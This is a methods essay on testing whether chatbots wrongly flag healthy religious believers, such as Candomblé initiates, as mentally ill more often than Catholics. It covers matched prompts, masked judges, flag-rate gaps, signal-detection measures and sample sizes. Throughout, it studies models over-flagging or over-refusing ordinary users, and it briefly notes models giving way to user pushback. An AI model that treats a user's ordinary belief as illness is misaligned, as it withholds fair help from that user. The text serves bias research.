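A model may flag a claim because it has not recognised the user's religion. Kadous and colleagues tested this by giving five models no information about the user's religion, one line stating it, or a full page of guidance. The difference between the best-served and worst-served traditions fell from 0.55 points with no information to 0.31 with the one line and 0.23 with the page. They infer that the models were mostly able to advise these believers but had not recognised their religion.

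A test of flagging could use three similar versions:

- The claim contains only the religion's vocabulary, such as the word "orixá".
- The user also says that she is an initiate of Candomblé.
- The user adds that members of her community often receive such messages.

If the gap disappears once the user names her religion, the model had probably failed to recognise it. If it disappears only after the explanation, the model probably lacked the information that such messages are ordinary in Candomblé, or did not use it. If the gap remains after the explanation, it has another cause. The researcher could also add versions in which only the user's name suggests a religion, since models can respond carefully to the word "Muslim" and less carefully to a Muslim name.

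Each claim also needs a version with signs of illness. These signs should be the same for every religion and should not resemble a religious practice. Six nights with almost no sleep and a sudden inability to work would be better signs than refusing food, because many religions require fasting. Clinicians who don't know which religion is involved should confirm which versions are worrying. Some of the healthy claims should be slightly ambiguous, like the borderline loan application that Mohammad and Sheikh wrote, because a test with only clear-cut claims could miss a real bias.

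The researcher should test every religion in each language used. If Candomblé claims were in Portuguese and Catholic ones in English, a gap in flagging could come from either the religion or the language. Kadous and colleagues tested only English.

Each claim has 96 versions, covering eight religions (counting the invented one), three levels of explanation, two levels of illness and two languages. A hundred claims would require 9,600 answers from each model, plus those for the speakers without a religion. This is feasible, since Kadous and colleagues collected 9,990 conversations from each model in their study.

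### What to record in each answer

For every answer, a judge should decide four things separately:

- whether it mentions illness as a possible explanation
- whether it advises psychiatric or psychological help because of the claim
- whether it challenges the claim
- whether it affirms the claim as true

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, developed seven similar yes-or-no questions with psychologists and psychiatrists. Two people applied the questions to 64 chatbot answers and agreed well (0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An earlier project by Park and colleagues used a 10-point scale and found very little agreement between automated judges and people. Reese and colleagues suggest that the scale and the overly broad criteria may have caused this.

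Their questions would need changes before anyone could use them to compare religions. All 16 of their user messages came from descriptions of patients with psychosis, so it was always wrong not to suggest professional help, though that would usually be right for a healthy initiate. One question also assumes that the user is delusional by referring to validating "the user's delusion". The judge should record only what the model did, without diagnosing the user. A judge that relied on a broad definition of religious delusion, like the one in *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries*, could count a respectful answer about an ordinary belief in demons as support for a delusion.

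A challenge counts as flagging only if it questions the user's grip on reality. In one FaithfulBench scenario, a bereaved daughter wants help budgeting for weekly sessions with a medium. A chatbot could object that Catholic teaching rejects mediums, which would challenge her plan without suggesting that she is ill. Testers need to record separately whether an answer affirms the user's claim, because an answer can recommend a psychiatrist and still agree that a spirit is giving the user orders.

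The researcher can add a control version in which the speaker decides to forgive his brother while out for a walk, without making a spiritual claim. If the model suggests therapy just as often in this version, the spiritual claim is probably not the reason. The judge should also note refusals and questions about violence, or the test will miss a model that treats Muslims as dangerous instead of ill.

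### Hiding the religion from the judges

Human raters and automated judges may see more or less illness in an answer depending on the religion it mentions. The researcher should therefore replace the names of religions, deities and rituals with neutral labels before anyone scores the answers. Some answers will still reveal the religion, for example by describing drumming or confession. Asking the judges to guess the religion shows how well the masking worked. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the researcher should compare scores for the answers whose religion they identified with scores for the others.

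In FaithfulBench, the judges could not see whether a model had been told the user's faith, but they knew which tradition was involved because they had to score the answer against its teachings. A judge who only looks for mentions of illness does not need to know the tradition.

High overall agreement with human raters doesn't show that a judge is fair. Suppose a model flags 10% of the claims from Catholics and 10% of those from initiates. The judge correctly identifies every flag, but it also wrongly reports a flag in 2% of the unflagged answers to Catholics and 8% of the unflagged answers to initiates. It is right about 95% of the time, yet it reports flag rates of 11.8% for Catholics and 17.2% for initiates, a 5.4-point gap caused entirely by its own errors.

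The researcher should compare the judge with human raters separately for each religion. The raters should come from several faiths, because people who share a background may share a blind spot. Israelsen and colleagues found almost perfect agreement among their six human raters, but they note that this shows consistency within their own research group.

Using several automated judges helps only if their errors differ. Reese and colleagues compared the majority vote of three judges with human ratings and found agreement of 0.74, while the best single judge reached 0.75. They chose judges that were not among the models they tested, so no model could favour its own answers. Judges are also slightly inconsistent. When Kadous and colleagues reran a judge on the same material, about 3% of its verdicts switched between positive and negative.

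### Calculating the flag-rate gap

The main result is the flag-rate gap:

gap = *f*A − *f*B

Here *f*A and *f*B are the shares of matched claims from religions A and B that the model flags. The sign of the gap shows which religion's claims the model flags more often. The researcher should calculate one gap for healthy claims and another for claims with signs of illness.

For example, a model might respond to 500 matched pairs of healthy claims, flagging only the initiate in 40 pairs, only the Catholic in 15, and treating both alike in the rest. The gap is (40 − 15) ÷ 500, or 5 percentage points. If the pairs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 8 points, which is the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well.

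It might seem more thorough to count every difference, whatever its direction. The mean absolute difference does this, and in the example it is (40 + 15) ÷ 500, or 11 points. But this measure can show a large gap where there is none. Suppose the model flags healthy claims from both religions 10% of the time, at random, and answers each prompt once. The chance that it flags one member of a pair but not the other is:

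0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18

The mean absolute difference would therefore average 18 points, even though the model treats the religions identically. Collecting more pairs only brings the result closer to 18. The difference shrinks slowly as you collect more answers to each prompt, and is still about 13 points with five answers per prompt.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that random variation inflates several common measures of inequality between groups. When a measure ignores the sign of a difference, chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Random variation also inflates the gap between the most and least flagged religions. If a model flagged eight religions at the same true rate of 10%, the highest and lowest rates observed in 100 independent answers per religion would typically differ by 8 or 9 percentage points. An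 ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't correct this because resampling adds more random variation. Lum and colleagues instead subtract the expected noise. In their example with income data, disparities that had looked statistically significant were no longer significant after this correction.

Published tests of religious bias use absolute measures too. MIRAGE's main measure of unequal decisions is absolute, although Mohammad and Sheikh also plan to report the signed version. Israelsen and colleagues score each model's overall asymmetry by averaging absolute differences, so any model whose answers vary at all would appear somewhat asymmetric. But they also found that differences between religions explained about 30% of the variation in scores, far more than chance would produce, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the absolute measure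 alone.

Opposite biases can cancel out when the signed gap is averaged across types of claim. For example, a model that flags initiates more often for possession and Catholics more often for visions could have an average gap of zero. The researcher should therefore also report the signed gap for each type of claim.

### Separating discrimination from threshold

Two models with the same false positive rate can have different faults. One might be unable to tell healthy initiates from ill ones, while the other might tell them apart well but flag on very little evidence. Signal detection theory separates these faults. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that in this theory, an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. In this test, the signal is illness and the report is a flag.

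Let *H* be the share of ill claims that the model flags and *F* the share of healthy ones. The function *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution, which converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.90) is 1.28 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64. Discrimination, *d*′, and threshold, *c*, are then:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] ÷ 2

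A higher *d*′ means the model separates ill from healthy claims better, and a lower *c* means it flags more readily. The table compares a model's treatment of Catholics with two ways it might treat initiates.

| | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Initiates, lower threshold | 0.98 | 0.20 | 2.90 | −0.61 |
| Initiates, poorer discrimination | 0.70 | 0.19 | 1.40 | 0.18 |

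In both cases, the model wrongly flags about a fifth of the healthy Candomblé initiates. The model with the lower threshold separates ill from healthy initiates about as well as it does Catholics, but it flags initiates on weaker evidence and misses only 2% of the ill ones. The model that is worse at telling ill from healthy initiates misses 30% of the ill ones. Making it more cautious about flagging would reduce false alarms but increase misses, so it probably needs to learn more about Candomblé.

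Real models show both kinds of change. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether models that carry out tasks hold back when they should. *d*′ barely changed from one generation of DeepSeek's models to the next (1.27 to 1.32), but *c* rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model needed more evidence before it held back. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, *d*′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78, and the threshold also changed.

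A lower *c* for initiates could mean that the model flags them on less evidence, or that it applies the same threshold to everyone but rates everything initiates write as showing more signs of illness. The formulas can't distinguish these explanations, because *c* measures the threshold relative to the midpoint between healthy and ill claims. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies as much among healthy claims as among ill ones. A comparison between religions is fair only if the signs of illness are equally clear in each.

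When a model flags all or none of the claims, *z* becomes infinite. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of claims. If a model flags all 40 ill claims, *H* becomes 40.5 ÷ 41, or 0.988, and *z*(*H*) is about 2.25.

The threshold may also depend on the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before a conversation. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to models' refusals of unsafe requests and finds that system prompts mainly move the threshold. If this also holds for flagging, testing a model without a system prompt could give misleading rates for the chatbot that people use, so researchers should test both the model alone and the chatbot.

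### How many answers the test needs

Suppose a model flags 5% of healthy Catholics and 10% of healthy initiates. The number of independent answers needed for each religion is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The two flag rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. The value 1.96 limits the chance of finding a gap where none exists to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). With rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 answers for each religion. Detecting a difference between 10% and 20% would take 196 answers for each religion, and between 5% and 6% more than 8,000. The same calculation applies to misses, for which the researcher needs a similar number of claims with signs of illness.

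Answers to the same claim are correlated. If a claim sounds alarming, the model may flag it every time, so the tenth answer adds little to the first nine. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per claim and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten answers per claim and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, so the researcher needs about 1,600 answers from 160 different claims. Collecting more answers per claim cannot make up for having too few claims. At the same correlation, 20 claims provide less information than 67 independent answers, however many times the model answers each one.

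Matching reduces this problem, because a claim that sounds alarming for one religion probably sounds alarming for the other, but the gap in flagging between the two can still vary from claim to claim. Guan used eight matched pairs in the experiment on Harrow's spirits and warns that the reported margins of error do not cover new materials. Kadous and colleagues handle the problem better by resampling whole scenarios when they estimate uncertainty, so that a few unusual scenarios are not counted as many separate pieces of evidence.

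The researcher should also choose the main comparison before seeing the results. Eight religions form 28 pairs, so even if a model treated them all alike, one or two pairs would probably differ significantly by chance.

### Testing long conversations

Testing how a model responds when a user explains herself takes more than one message. In FaithfulBench, every user pushes back once against the model's advice. The model partly gave way in about one in six of the conversations where it knew the user's religion and had first given advice that fitted it. A test of flagging could have each speaker reply, "People in my community hear such messages all the time." This is relevant evidence when the speaker is a healthy initiate, and a model that accepts it from a Pentecostal should also accept it from her. The reply should not end the model's concern about a speaker of any religion who has not slept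 for six nights.

Small gaps can also grow over a conversation. If a model has a 1% chance of flagging a Catholic in each reply and a 2% chance of flagging an initiate, and the replies are independent, it will flag about 15% of the Catholics and 28% of the initiates at least once in a 16-reply conversation. The researcher should report the gap per reply and per conversation, along with how soon the first flag appears.

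Long conversations with simulated users are hard to compare because each user responds to what the model has just written, so after a few turns the Catholic and the initiate may be discussing different things. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their comparison of instructions and suggest replaying fixed conversations. To compare religions this way, the researcher would write one conversation history, adapt it for each faith and have the model produce only the next reply. Any difference would come from that reply, but the earlier replies would not be the model's own. Free conversations are more realistic and show how differences build up, so a thorough test would include both.

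Where in the conversation the user mentions her religion may also matter. In a companion experiment by Kadous and colleagues, guidance about a religion lost some of its effect as more unrelated text separated it from the question. If an initiate names Candomblé in her first message, the mention might therefore no longer keep her claims from being flagged twenty messages later. The researcher can test this by moving the sentence that names the religion to different points in the conversation.

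### What a null result would establish

If the researcher finds no significant gap, the confidence interval shows how large a gap could still exist. Suppose a model flags 5% of healthy claims from both Catholics and initiates, with 430 independent answers for each. The interval runs from about −3 to +3 percentage points, so the model could still wrongly flag initiates over 50% more often than Catholics. To show with 80% power that the gap is smaller than 2 points in either direction, the researcher would need about 2,000 independent answers for each religion, assuming the true gap is zero.

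A null result also means little if the model rarely flags anyone. A model that flagged 1% of healthy and 2% of ill claims from every religion would have no gap between religions, but it would miss nearly everyone who needed help. The researcher therefore has to report *H* and *F* for each religion alongside the gaps.

Even a precise null result would apply only to the religions, claims, languages and model version tested. Companies can change a model without changing its name. Guan notes that the model names used in requests did not guarantee a fixed version, and had to exclude one set of Qwen's answers because it came from a mix of servers and gave different results. A researcher should record the date and settings of every test, and repeat it when the model or its system prompt changes.
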